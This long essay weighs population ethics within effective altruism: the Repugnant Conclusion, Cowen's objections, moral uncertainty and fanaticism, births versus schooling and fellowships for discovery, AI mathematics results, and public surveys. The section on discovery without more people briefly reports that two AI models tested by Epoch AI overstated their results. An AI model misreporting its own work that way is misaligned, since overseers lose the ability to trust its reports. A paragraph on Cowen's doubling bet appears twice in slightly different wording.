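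If MacAskill could prove that Alexander's axioms require him to let seagulls peck out his eyes, Alexander would switch to other axioms. If every set of axioms led to something terrible in extreme cases, he would stop applying them to extreme cases and keep World A. If someone offered him a series of 28 switches, each an apparent improvement, that ended with the seagulls, he would refuse the first, even though he admits it looks like an improvement. He also admits that this attitude is "anti-intellectual."

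Refusing to follow an argument to its end is more reasonable than it sounds. A pupil who sees a proof that 1 = 2 should conclude that it contains a mistake even before finding it, which is usually a hidden division by zero. If an argument is valid and its conclusion is almost certainly false, then at least one premise is almost certainly false too, however good each one looks. Small doubts about the premises also add up, so someone who is 90% sure of each of six independent premises should be only 53% sure that all six are true.

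Refusing the first switch is also sensible if you know that the others will follow. But if somebody offers to add 5 billion happy people without making anyone worse off, and no further switches follow, accepting doesn't lead to the outcome Alexander wants to avoid. Paying for nine more births in Flint doesn't commit a donor to a world of a trillion people either. Alexander's refusal addresses the argument's final conclusion but doesn't settle the question of births today.

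This kind of refusal is dangerous because anyone can use it to ignore any unwelcome argument. Alexander's review retells MacAskill's account of Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who campaigned against slavery in the 18th century, when hardly anyone questioned it. Slave owners could have said that Lay's reasoning led somewhere crazy and that they preferred not to play the philosophy game. But a refusal deserves more suspicion when it benefits the person refusing, and slave owners profited from slavery, whereas Alexander gains nothing from preferring one imaginary world to another.

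### Why wellbeing takes over

The economist Tyler Cowen (1996) argues in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* that the problem extends beyond population ethics to any theory that weighs wellbeing against other values. McLaughlin presents the argument as follows.

1. The theory can compare any two options. Cowen calls this universal domain.
2. It gives weight to wellbeing and also to other things, such as freedom, justice or art.
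3. Take two worlds, A and B, where A is far better in every respect except possibly wellbeing.
4. Keep adding wellbeing to B and change nothing else.
5. Either B eventually becomes the better world, however bad it is in every other way, or it never does.
6. If it never does, further additions of wellbeing must count for less and less, until they count for almost nothing.

Step 6 is the mathematical fact that if a quantity keeps rising but never passes a certain ceiling, its increases must shrink towards zero. So as wellbeing grows, either it eventually outweighs everything else or further gains almost stop mattering. Effective altruists have reason to dislike both results, because they want to leave room for other values and also think that scale matters.

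Suppose World A has 10 billion happy people, plus freedom, art and science, which are together worth 500 points. World B is a dictatorship with no art or science, though its people are just as happy. The table shows two ways of giving points for happy people. The first gives one point per billion. The second has a ceiling of 100 and gives 100 × *n*/(*n* + 10) points for *n* billion people.

| Happy people | Points with no ceiling | Points with a ceiling |
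|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 | 50 |
| 20 billion | 20 | 66.67 |
| 1,000 billion | 1,000 | 99.01 |
| 1,010 billion | 1,010 | 99.02 |

With no ceiling, World A scores 510, so World B overtakes it once B has more than 510 billion people. If freedom, art and science were worth a million points, B would still overtake A, but it would need about a million billion people.

With the ceiling, World A scores 550 and World B can never reach 100. But 10 billion extra people, more than are alive today, add about 17 points to a world of 10 billion and only 0.01 to a world of 1,000 billion. In the larger world, losing a museum worth 0.02 points would be worse than losing the chance to add 10 billion happy lives.

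Cowen considers a ceiling the most promising way out but doubts that it solves the underlying problem, because the same problem arises when nobody new is born. In the Paradox of the Chairs, everyone already has a good life, and a windfall can either make 20 million people fantastically happy or make everybody's chair very slightly more comfortable. If the 20 million would gain 50 points each, the total gain is a billion points, while a thousandth of a point each for 10 trillion people adds up to 10 billion. In another case, one person can have either 200 ecstatic years or an immensely long life that is barely worth living.

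Neutrality about adding people doesn't resolve the examples of the chairs and the long life, since neither involves creating anyone. A critic who rejects the total view because it lets small benefits outweigh everything else therefore has to explain what prevents this among people who already exist.

### Giving up some comparisons

McLaughlin would give up step 1. On this view, different goods are valuable in different ways, and no single scale covers them all. It is often obvious which of two options is better, and when it isn't, we have to judge the particular case. Once World B's population is large enough, no theory can rank it against World A. Extra wellbeing still matters at that point, but it doesn't automatically outweigh other goods.

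McLaughlin is somewhat more than 60% confident in a position like this, and thinks many effective altruists already behave as if they held it. They could keep using utilitarian arithmetic to choose between charities without treating it as a complete theory of morality. They would have no rule for when to stop using it. McLaughlin replies, borrowing from Bernard Williams, that we can have good reason to draw a line somewhere even if there is no particular place where we have to draw it.

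Cowen had considered this way out in 1996 and called it "a surrender, not a solution." We find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant because we compare the two worlds and think the smaller one is better. If nobody can compare them, we have to give up that judgement too, which is a serious loss. McLaughlin can still judge that World A is better in this case, but has no general theory to show that someone who disagrees is wrong.

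Cowen later took a different approach in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (2001). He points out that the argument for the conclusion first fixes how poor the lives in the larger world are, then picks a population big enough to make up for it. He compares this to Pascal's Wager, where a large enough reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is. Cowen proposes that we decide in advance which populations to compare. The list might contain 50 billion people with a welfare of 800 each, a total of 40 trillion, and 40 trillion people with a welfare of 0.3 each, a total of 12 trillion. The smaller population is then better even on the total view, and every extra good life still counts as an improvement.

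Cowen defends having a limit partly by arguing that the universe seems to contain finite matter and energy. But that limit is too high to help much, because Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated lives per century would fit within it and, at 0.3 each, would easily outweigh the 50 billion.

### Stop 2 or stop 17

Cowen put his case to MacAskill in July 2022 in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, an episode of Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. He suggested that utilitarian reasoning works only at a middle scale. In his view, we can use it to judge whether rent control is a good idea, but not to decide how to live our own lives or what to do about the whole of nature.

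MacAskill admitted that he too gets off the train somewhere, meaning that he stops following the argument at some point. If there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a God who can create infinite value, expected value implies that we should pursue that chance above everything else, but he doesn't. Cowen asked why he didn't then get off at "stop 2, not stop 17." MacAskill agreed that this was a hard choice.

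Cowen asked MacAskill about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world, including its future, and a 49% chance of destroying it all. Each bet raises expected value by 2%. After ten in a row, expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had told Cowen he would take the bet. MacAskill's intuition was against such bets, though he thought any answer would probably have implausible consequences. Cowen's explanation was that moral reasoning has limits.

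Cowen tested MacAskill with a bet that has a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world, including its future, and a 49% chance of destroying it all. Each bet raises expected value by 2%. Ten in a row raise it by 22%, but leave only about a 1 in 840 chance that anything still exists. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had told Cowen that he would take the bet. MacAskill wanted better odds, because he also gives weight to moral views that would reject the bet. Cowen then offered a 90% chance of doubling and a 10% chance of destruction, played 200 times, which leaves about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance that anything survives. MacAskill thought that any answer was likely to have implausible consequences.

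His question about where the reasoning breaks down is less damaging than it looks. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but children and adults still differ. Cowen still has to explain why arithmetic that works for a thousand people fails for a trillion, and his suggestion that moral reasoning always involves some partiality only begins to do that. But someone who stops following the argument where Cowen does can still calculate whether a baby bonus is worth its price, because that is a policy question, like whether rent control works.

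In the same conversation, MacAskill seemed to have no objection to subsidising births, so Cowen asked why he wouldn't also discourage abortion, even if it were only the "37th-best way" to increase the population. MacAskill answered that giving to charity makes the world better too, but it doesn't follow that we should lock up people who don't give. He said we have to take account of different moral perspectives.

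### When an unlikely theory decides everything

MacAskill, who calls himself neither a utilitarian nor a pluralist, gives a general answer to the train, which is to look for a compromise between several moral views. He usually does this by weighting each view by his credence, or degree of belief, in it, as in the earlier example that led to a low critical level. The weighted total is called expected moral value.

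Weighting moral theories by credence requires a common scale. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares 4 people at an average welfare of 50 with 16 people at an average of 25. Moving to the larger population is a loss of 25 on the average view and a gain of 200 on the total view. With 50% credence in each view, the expected gain is 87.5. But the average view's numbers could equally be written in units a million times smaller. The loss would then be 25 million, and the smaller population would have the higher expected value.

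Greaves and Ord describe a natural scale for comparing the total view with a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now. A point of wellbeing for someone alive today has the same value on both views. The two then differ only about future people, whom the total view counts in full and the person-affecting view ignores.

Suppose a policy costs each of 8 billion people one point of wellbeing and leads to *N* extra people at 50. The person-affecting view counts this as a loss of 8 billion. The total view counts it as 50*N* minus 8 billion. If *p* is your credence in the total view and the rest goes to the person-affecting view, the expected moral value is:

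50*Np* − 8 billion

This is positive when *N* is greater than 160 million divided by *p*.

| Credence in the total view | Extra people needed to justify the policy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 320 million |
| 10% | 1.6 billion |
| 1% | 16 billion |
| One in a million | 160 trillion |

The utilitarian in Karnofsky's dialogue counted an expected 10¹⁶ future people. If that many extra lives depended on the policy, a credence of about one in 60 million would be enough to justify it. Greaves and Ord show a similar result for a wide range of theories. When the populations at stake are large enough, expected moral value ranks the options as the total view or a critical-level theory would, however little credence one has in that view. They have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject ranking options by expected moral value.

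A theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false decides what they should do because so much is at stake if it is true. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Someone who turned to moral uncertainty to avoid the population-maximising conclusion may therefore still reach it.

Weighing moral theories by credence doesn't always support the case for more people. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, notes that views on which suffering matters more than happiness are also unbounded. Suppose 1% of 10¹⁶ future people would have lives with a welfare of −50 and the rest would have lives at 50. The total view counts this future as a gain of about 5 × 10¹⁷. A theory that counts only suffering, but gives each point of it 1,000 times as much weight, counts it as a loss of 5 × 10¹⁸. With a credence of 1% in each theory, preventing that future would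 have the higher expected value.

### Stopping one theory from dominating

One remedy is to cap the value that can be at stake under any theory. If the gain from extra people under the total view were capped at a trillion points, a 1% credence in that view would add at most 10 billion to the calculation, which could still outweigh the 8 billion points that people alive now would lose under the policy. A 0.5% credence would add at most 5 billion, too little to outweigh that loss however many extra people there were. How much one believes the theory therefore matters again. But somebody has to choose the cap, and near it large numbers of extra people add almost no value, as in Cowen's argument. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, also find that theories on which extra lives have diminishing value still have repugnant implications, given plausible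 assumptions about how many people live over the whole of history.

Another remedy is variance voting, discussed in MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). It rescales the theories so that every theory's values have the same spread across the available options. If there are only two options, the difference in value between them is then the same size under every theory, so a theory with 1% credence loses to one with 99%, however many people are involved. But as a commenter on McLaughlin's post acknowledged, the scale depends on which options are available, so adding a third option can change the ranking of the first two.

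A third idea is a moral parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. With 1% credence, the total view would have one delegate out of 100. That delegate couldn't outvote the others but might support them on questions that matter less on the total view, in return for a small budget for preventing extinction. McLaughlin replies that the parliament avoids fanaticism only because it doesn't put every option on one scale. He asks why we should insist that all values within a theory can be compared if we can accept that some theories can't be. A commenter answered that the reasons some theories can't be compared may not apply to values within a theory. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out McLaughlin's position.

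Open Philanthropy dealt with the problem by dividing its money, which it called worldview diversification. When Cotra gave the interview, it had three main worldviews. One focused on people in the near term, one also included animals, and one focused on the long-term future. Cotra described three ways to divide a budget between them:

- Give everything to the worldview with the most at stake, which would probably be longtermism even at a credence of 1% or 10%.
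- Divide the money by credence, so that a worldview with 1% credence gets $10 million out of $1 billion.
- Follow the deal that supporters of the three worldviews would have made before they knew what the world was like.

Cotra favoured a mixture. The third method, a fairness agreement, could work like insurance. Longtermists might agree to give up most of their share if the only threat to humanity turned out to be an asteroid with a one-in-10-million chance of hitting us, in return for getting more if the world turned out to be dangerous. It is hard to know what they should have expected beforehand. The future could include a vast number of stars, for instance, but nobody can say whether that is more or fewer than they should have predicted.

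Dividing the money also depends on how one counts worldviews, since longtermists could get a second share by splitting into two camps. But this method needs no common scale, and no single worldview can receive the whole budget unless the first method takes over.

It also makes funding for births very unlikely. If each group spends its share on what it considers best, an option that nobody ranks first gets nothing, even if everyone thinks it is good. Longtermists would choose preventing extinction over baby bonuses, and near-termists would choose bed nets. Cotra mentioned that economic growth might one day become a worldview with its own share, which would give the instrumental case for more people its best chance.

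## Whether births, opportunity or machines limit discovery

Cotra raised the possibility of a funder setting money aside for economic growth. That funder would still have to decide how to spend it. If the world makes too few discoveries because it has too few people, the funder should consider paying for births. If many talented people never get to use their talent, schools and fellowships would probably lead to more discoveries, and sooner.

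### Pupils and teachers

In 2025 Spears and Geruso wrote in the *New York Times* that a large population is the way to solve humanity's problems. The economist John Quiggin (2025), in *The Arguments for More (or Fewer) People*, replied that the world already fails to use the people it has. Hundreds of millions of children, many of them girls in poor countries, never get the schooling they need to use their talents. Even in rich countries, many people can't get the university education that scientists and engineers need. Quiggin thinks that having more children makes it harder to educate them all. He compares his argument to Thomas Gray's *Elegy*, an 18th-century poem in which the poet imagines that some of the people buried in a village churchyard could have been great poets.

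The philosopher Kenny Easwaran objected in the comments that it takes people to educate people, so a larger population also has more teachers. Quiggin answered that children can't teach other children. The number of adults is fixed for now, and each extra birth gives them one more child to feed and teach.

Easwaran is right if the population is larger but stable, while Quiggin is right if it is still growing. Suppose everyone studies until 20, works until 65 and dies at 80. A population of constant size has 44 young people for every 100 workers, whether it contains a million people or ten billion. A population that grows by 1% a year has 61, though it also has 25 pensioners per 100 workers instead of 33, which offsets about half of the increase in young people. If births rise once and then level off, the strain on schools passes when the larger generation grows up. Falling numbers also cause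 problems, as another reader pointed out. Rural schools in Japan have had to close for lack of pupils.

Births and schooling compete mainly for money, since a baby in Michigan doesn't take a classroom seat from a girl in Niger. Quiggin's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about which to fund first.

### Talent that goes unused

The best-known evidence on wasted talent in a rich country is *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Bell, Chetty and colleagues. They linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama.

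Differences in ability might explain some of this, but the gaps remained among children with similar maths scores early in primary school. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors while they were young were more likely to become inventors, usually in the same field as those around them. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up near women who did, but growing up near male inventors had no such effect. Better schools alone would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern, so meeting inventors, or at least knowing they exist, seems to matter.

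*The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere*, an essay on growth in poor countries, cites the team's estimate that the United States could have four times as much innovation if women, members of minorities and people who grew up poor invented things as often as men from rich families. To get the same increase from population alone, the country would need about 1.4 billion people.

That estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It assumes that the new inventors would be as productive as the present ones and wouldn't displace them. Some would also have to give up other useful careers, such as medicine. The study shows that growing up near inventors helps, but not that a cheap programme, such as school visits by inventors, would have the same effect.

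The evidence from poorer countries comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school pupils all attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) recorded the mathematics publications and citations, up to 2015, of all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications, and a gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department.

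Agarwal and Gaule could therefore compare teenagers who were equally good at mathematics but came from different countries. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% less and were cited 56% less than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to earn one from a top department.

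If contestants from all countries had been as productive as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced 10% more publications and received 17% more citations. This gain is much smaller than a quadrupling, mainly because the study includes only Olympiad contestants, who had already overcome most of the obstacles. Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018) makes the same point, that most potentially great mathematicians in poor countries are lost long before the contest. But if output rises in proportion to population, even a 10% gain is as much as one would expect from adding 820 million people to the world.

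High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but won 64% of the gold medals. If other countries produced teenage gold medallists at the same rate per person, there would be over four times as many. These figures exaggerate the gap, though, because each country can send at most six contestants, whether it is India or Luxembourg.

The study doesn't show why contestants from poorer countries publish less. Some may enter the contest to get into a good university and have little interest in research. Some may train harder for it, so that the same score reflects less ability. Others may need a job that pays well straight away. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that they were more likely to work in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs, but some may be doing valuable work that an online search would miss.

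The costs are also unknown. A few fellowships for outstanding students would be cheap, while improving the universities of poor countries could be very expensive. New talent can displace existing talent, as happened when Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after 1991 and pushed some Americans out of the field. If the number of research jobs stays the same, finding more gifted people, or giving birth to more of them, raises the quality of research more than the quantity.

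### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The value of an extra researcher, whether newly born or newly educated, depends on how much one researcher can still discover. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured this by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the number of researchers working on it.

Their most famous example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate held for decades, but by 2014 sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity in chips halved about every ten years. Similarly, American crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. The economy-wide slowdown that led Jones to revise Romer's equation came despite a roughly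 twentyfold rise in research effort since the 1930s.

Part of the decline depends on how one measures progress. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn yields, which rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year between 1980 and 2008, with roughly constant research effort. That is growth of 1.5% on a yield of 100 bushels, but 1% on a yield of 150, so by Bloom and colleagues' measure research became a third less productive. Measured in bushels added per year, it was about as productive at the end as at the beginning. The choice of measure can't explain the result for chips, where the number of researchers rose 18-fold and the growth rate stayed the same, unless one thinks that adding a billion transistors to a chip is a million times as useful as adding a thousand.

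*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. It tracks the patents of all American firms over 45 years and counts patents as ideas instead of inferring ideas from growth. By this measure, firms get more ideas from a given amount of research than they used to. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes the paper's first version, says the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, though the data are too variable to rule out no change. Breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones, as with the patents for the telephone and frozen food.

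The link between a firm's patents and its growth has also held fairly steady, but firms' growth after accounting for patents has fallen. An Asterisk article attributes this to markets, in which less productive firms have kept or gained customers at the expense of more productive ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) also finds that firms produce ideas as fast as before, but that ideas become obsolete twice as quickly, so firms need more of them just to keep up.

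Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a firm can split one invention into several patents or take them out mainly to keep rivals away. The breakthrough measure is harder to inflate, but it still records what other inventors wrote about, not how much anyone benefited. The benefit from a researcher is the number of ideas they produce times the benefit from each idea. Bloom and colleagues think the number of ideas per researcher has fallen, while Fort and colleagues think growth has slowed for other reasons. In both accounts, adding researchers now produces less growth than it once did, so the dispute matters less than it first appears for someone deciding whether to pay for a birth. But if Fort and colleagues are right, governments could get more out of existing researchers by making markets more competitive, without waiting for more births.

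### Why both sides cite the same decline

People who want more births cite the decline in research productivity because, as in Jones's model, steady progress then needs more and more researchers. People who doubt the value of births point out that a child born today will achieve less as a researcher than someone working now. In chip research, productivity falls by about 80% in 25 years. Even if the economy grows by 2% a year over that time, making each percentage point of progress worth more, an extra researcher would add only about 30% as much value as one does today.

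Both inferences are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A government deciding whether to let its population halve needs to know how many researchers continued growth will require, while a donor who can pay for nine births in Flint needs to know how much one extra researcher will add.

Chetan Murthy, a commenter on Quiggin's post, gives another reason to think that the absence of any one researcher would delay discovery only slightly. Murthy cites the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who argued that the inventors of photography and photocopying were years ahead of anyone else, whereas researchers in a modern field such as high-temperature superconductivity have rivals about six months behind. If one of these researchers had never been born, the discovery would have come about six months later.

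This is a good argument about a single researcher in a crowded field, but it doesn't apply to all the field's researchers at once. If half of them had never been born, many of their rivals would be missing too. In neglected fields, such as the study of a rare disease, the next person to have the same idea might not come along for decades.

Quiggin thinks the arts have a similar problem. Critics admired Han van Meegeren's forgeries of the Dutch painter Vermeer while they believed the paintings were genuine. A painter who could work in that style today still wouldn't be another Vermeer, because Vermeer has already done it. Unless the number of possible styles is infinite, finding an original one keeps getting harder. A thousand people with Mozart's gifts might therefore give the world much less than a thousand times what Mozart did.

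### Two ways to double the number of researchers

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, everyone lives to 80 and one million people work as researchers, from age 25 to 65. The country could double the share of people who do research, which takes five years of training, or it could keep that share the same and double births from 1.25 million a year to 2.5 million.

The country has no extra researchers for 25 years after doubling its births. The number of researchers then rises slowly for another 40 years, as larger generations replace smaller ones.

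| Years after the decision | Extra researchers with a larger share | Extra researchers with more births | Extra years of research done with a larger share | Extra years of research done with more births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 million | 0 | 20 million | 0 |
| 45 | 1 million | 500,000 | 40 million | 5 million |
| 65 | 1 million | 1 million | 60 million | 20 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 1 million | 95 million | 55 million |

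Both plans lead to the same number of researchers after 65 years, but the one that relies on births never makes up the 40 million years of research lost in the meantime. It also requires the country to raise about 31 million extra children before the first of them becomes a researcher. Doubling the share reduces the country's number of other workers by about 2%.

Births have advantages that the table doesn't show. The share of people in research can't keep doubling, since six doublings from 1% would bring it to 64%. The second million researchers may also be less able than the first. If ability follows a bell curve and the country already picks its most able 1%, those researchers average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the next 1% average about 2.2. But the American and Olympiad studies suggest that no country selects nearly so well, so many people in the second million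 would be as able as those in the first.

For exceptional people, the comparison comes down to a product:

contributors = population × share who are exceptional × share of those who get the chance to contribute

If only a quarter of exceptional people get the chance to contribute to discovery, widening opportunity can at most quadruple the number who do. Population growth has no such limit until a country runs out of room, but while opportunity stays this narrow, three-quarters of the additional exceptional people won't get the chance either. Widening opportunity first therefore makes any later births more valuable to discovery.

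In the imaginary country, 25,000 of the 1.25 million babies born each year become researchers, or one in 50. At Flint's price of $107,000 per birth, an extra researcher would cost about $5.4 million and start work in 25 years. If a doctoral place costs $250,000, the same money would pay for 21 of them. Even if only one student in ten would otherwise have left research, those places would add two researchers within about five years. The calculation leaves out what the other 49 children do, which Spears and Geruso would consider a serious omission.

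If births were cheaper, funding them could add researchers at a lower cost than funding doctoral places. The campaign against car seat rules, described earlier, had an estimated cost of $2,500 per birth, based on invented odds of success. At that price, each extra researcher would cost $125,000, compared with $2.5 million through doctoral places. A patient donor who really could buy births for $2,500 each would have a good reason to do so, provided that research still needs people when the children grow up.

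### Discovery without more people

Mathematics, the subject in which Agarwal and Gaule measured lost talent, is also where machines have made the most progress. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025.

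The results were also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October of 372 results, which came from posing about 4,000 problems to one model. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the figure to about $1,000 to $11,000. That is still a tiny fraction of the cost of producing a mathematician by paying for births, which also takes 25 years.

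Machines have done less well at devising new methods for AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

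A mathematical problem is stated exactly, and a proof can be checked line by line. Someone looking for a better training method has to decide what to try, run slow and noisy experiments, and judge whether an improvement is real. Most of the discoveries that the instrumental case depends on, such as cures, are more like finding a training method. But the two findings also involve different models, so some of the gap may be due to the models' strength rather than the tasks' difficulty. AI is improving so fast that a result from October is weak evidence about what it will be able to do in 2027, let alone in 2051, when a child born now would start work.

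Solving a problem also doesn't mean that anyone benefits from the answer. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He had no doubt that some would prove useful once mathematicians understood the ideas in them, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well.

If machines find ideas faster than people can understand and test them, trained people could become more valuable for a time. A hospital with a hundred promising new drugs, for example, needs more staff to run trials. But this is a reason to train adults now. A baby born in 2026 would have a research career from about 2051 to 2091, and can add to discovery only if people still matter to research then. A donor who thinks there is an 80% chance that people won't matter should multiply the cost of an extra useful researcher by five, from $5.4 million at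 Flint's price to about $27 million. The same doubt applies less strongly to educating a ten-year-old, who could start work by about 2041.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

None of these studies compares extra births directly with extra opportunity. Romania's abortion ban, described earlier, almost doubled births in 1967 and so offers a possible test. Researchers could count how many people born that year went on to earn doctorates, publish research or take out patents, and compare them with people born a year or two earlier. The larger generation should have produced nearly twice as many contributors if the number of people limits discovery, but about the same number if the limit is places in good schools and laboratories. The test would be imperfect, because many of the parents had not wanted another child and Romania in the 1980s was a poor place to start a career in science.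 Studying other sudden rises in births would help to show whether the result was general.

A randomised trial would provide the most useful evidence on opportunity. A foundation could choose by lottery among equally promising teenagers in poor countries, pay for the winners' studies, and compare their later work with that of the losers. This would settle why Olympiad contestants from poor countries publish less, and it would give a cost per extra contributor to compare with the cost of adding one through more births. Ninety per cent of the contestants who earned a doctorate in mathematics did so within 13 years of their last Olympiad, so the trial would take about 15 years to produce clear results. It would also have to count the people the winners displaced.

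Economists could decide between Bloom and Fort by following individual inventions from the laboratory into use. In a hypothetical example from Asterisk, plant breeders keep producing better seeds but farmers don't buy them, perhaps because they haven't heard of the seeds or consider them risky. Yields would then stagnate even though research was going well. If many good inventions go unused in this way, more inventors would mostly produce more unused inventions.

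Researchers may answer the question about machines first. They can repeat Epoch AI's test on each new generation of models, using human methods the models could not have seen, and other groups could run similar tests in biology or chemistry. If models begin to match these methods regularly, the instrumental case for births will lose most of its force within a few years.

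## What surveys and experiments show people believe

Effective altruists have written a lot about why they reject the population-maximising conclusion, but those who write aren't a random sample of the movement. No published survey seems to have asked effective altruists whether enlarging the population is the best use of resources, so the evidence about their views is indirect. Psychologists and economists have studied the general public more carefully, though mostly in the United States.

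### What effective altruists say and fund

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports on surveys of about 375 effective altruists and AI safety researchers, covering their backgrounds, personalities and opinions. Surveys like these can show, for example, how many effective altruists are longtermists, but a longtermist may want the future to be safe without wanting more people in it.

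*Population ethics is a big deal* (Dickens, 2026) presents an online quiz of 13 to 17 questions. Dickens thinks many people hold contradictory views about population without noticing. Because people choose whether to take the quiz, its results can't show how common a view is. It can also misclassify respondents. One philosopher leaned towards a person-affecting view, on which adding a miserable person to a world makes it no worse. Because the philosopher wasn't certain of this, they answered that the world without the miserable person was better, and the quiz classified them as holding a different theory.

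In July 2025, Chappell started a debate on the EA Forum in which readers rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that depopulation is bad. About 70 people voted, and 13 left comments with their score attached. Eight of the commenters disagreed, with strengths from 50% to 100%, and five agreed, with strengths from 60% to 100%. One of the five works with Spears and Geruso. Four of the 13 changed their scores during the debate, each moving further in the direction they already leaned.

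These votes are hard to interpret. As one reader pointed out, a strong "disagree" could mean that depopulation would be good or that it hardly matters. Two people who voted on opposite sides would also give a donor much the same advice. One, who scored 60% in favour of the statement, thought depopulation mattered less than existential risk or factory farming. The other, who scored 50% against it, wanted more mainstream funding for the problem, but no money taken from AI risk, animal welfare or global poverty.

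In the comments, one reader asked whether "More Good is Better" implies that an Earth with a trillion people would be better than ours. The reader didn't think it would be. Chappell, a prominent defender of extra lives, replied that people can agree that massive depopulation is bad without agreeing on an ideal population. Chappell called the question of the ideal a distraction and didn't ask readers to accept the population-maximising conclusion.

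The movement's spending is better evidence. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell and with being the first big funder of the American campaign to build more homes. Cheaper homes may lead to a few more births as a side effect, since a third child often needs another bedroom. People who thought births were the best use of money would presumably pay for them directly, but birth rates aren't among the movement's main causes.

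Spending is much weaker evidence of whether effective altruists think extra people are *good*. A cause that nobody ranks first may get nothing, and a few large funders decide where much of the money goes. Some of the money for preventing extinction also comes from people who value the trillions of lives that might follow.

The number of children members have doesn't settle what they believe either. In 2021 a Forum member asked why so few effective altruists and rationalists (members of a neighbouring online community) have children, and the question drew 80 comments. If that impression is right, few members live as though they had a duty to enlarge the population. But some may have children later, and others, like MacAskill, think having children can be good but don't plan to have any.

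### Adding one happy person

For *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine experiments on the public, with 5,776 participants in total. They recruited Americans online and typically paid them about 40 cents each.

Two of the experiments tested whether people are neutral about adding people to the world. In the first, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated whether adding one more person would make the world better or worse, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The new person was either as happy or as unhappy as anyone could be. In the second experiment, 369 people answered similar questions about an empty world or one with 10 billion people whose lives were neutral.

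| World before the addition | Average rating with a very happy person added | Average rating with a very unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 1 million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Someone who accepts neutrality would rate adding the happy person at 4. The average participant thought that adding this person made the world better by about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse. This also counts against the procreation asymmetry as a description of what most people think.

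In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) asked participants about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that the prospect of a life full of happiness and the prospect of a life full of suffering were both morally relevant to the decision. Only 15% thought that suffering alone was relevant. Spears didn't ask how much each mattered, so some of the 75% may still give suffering much more weight.

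The averages may also hide a large minority who are neutral. In the first experiment, the average and spread would have been almost the same if 38% of participants had answered 4 (neutral), 28% had answered 5, 24% had answered 6 and 10% had answered 7. Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the paper in October 2025, asked for the full distributions for this sort of reason. One of the evaluators objected to turning averages into statements about what "people believe".

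The happy person in these experiments was also at the top of the scale. Some defenders of neutrality make an exception for extremely good lives, so they could give the same answer and still be neutral about an ordinary happy child. Participants may also have been thinking about more than the new person's happiness. A commenter on Caviola's Forum post, *The psychology of population ethics*, found it very hard to get people to set aside a child's effects on parents and society. Something other than the new person's wellbeing must explain why participants in the first experiment thought it slightly better to add someone whose life was neutral (average rating 4.23).

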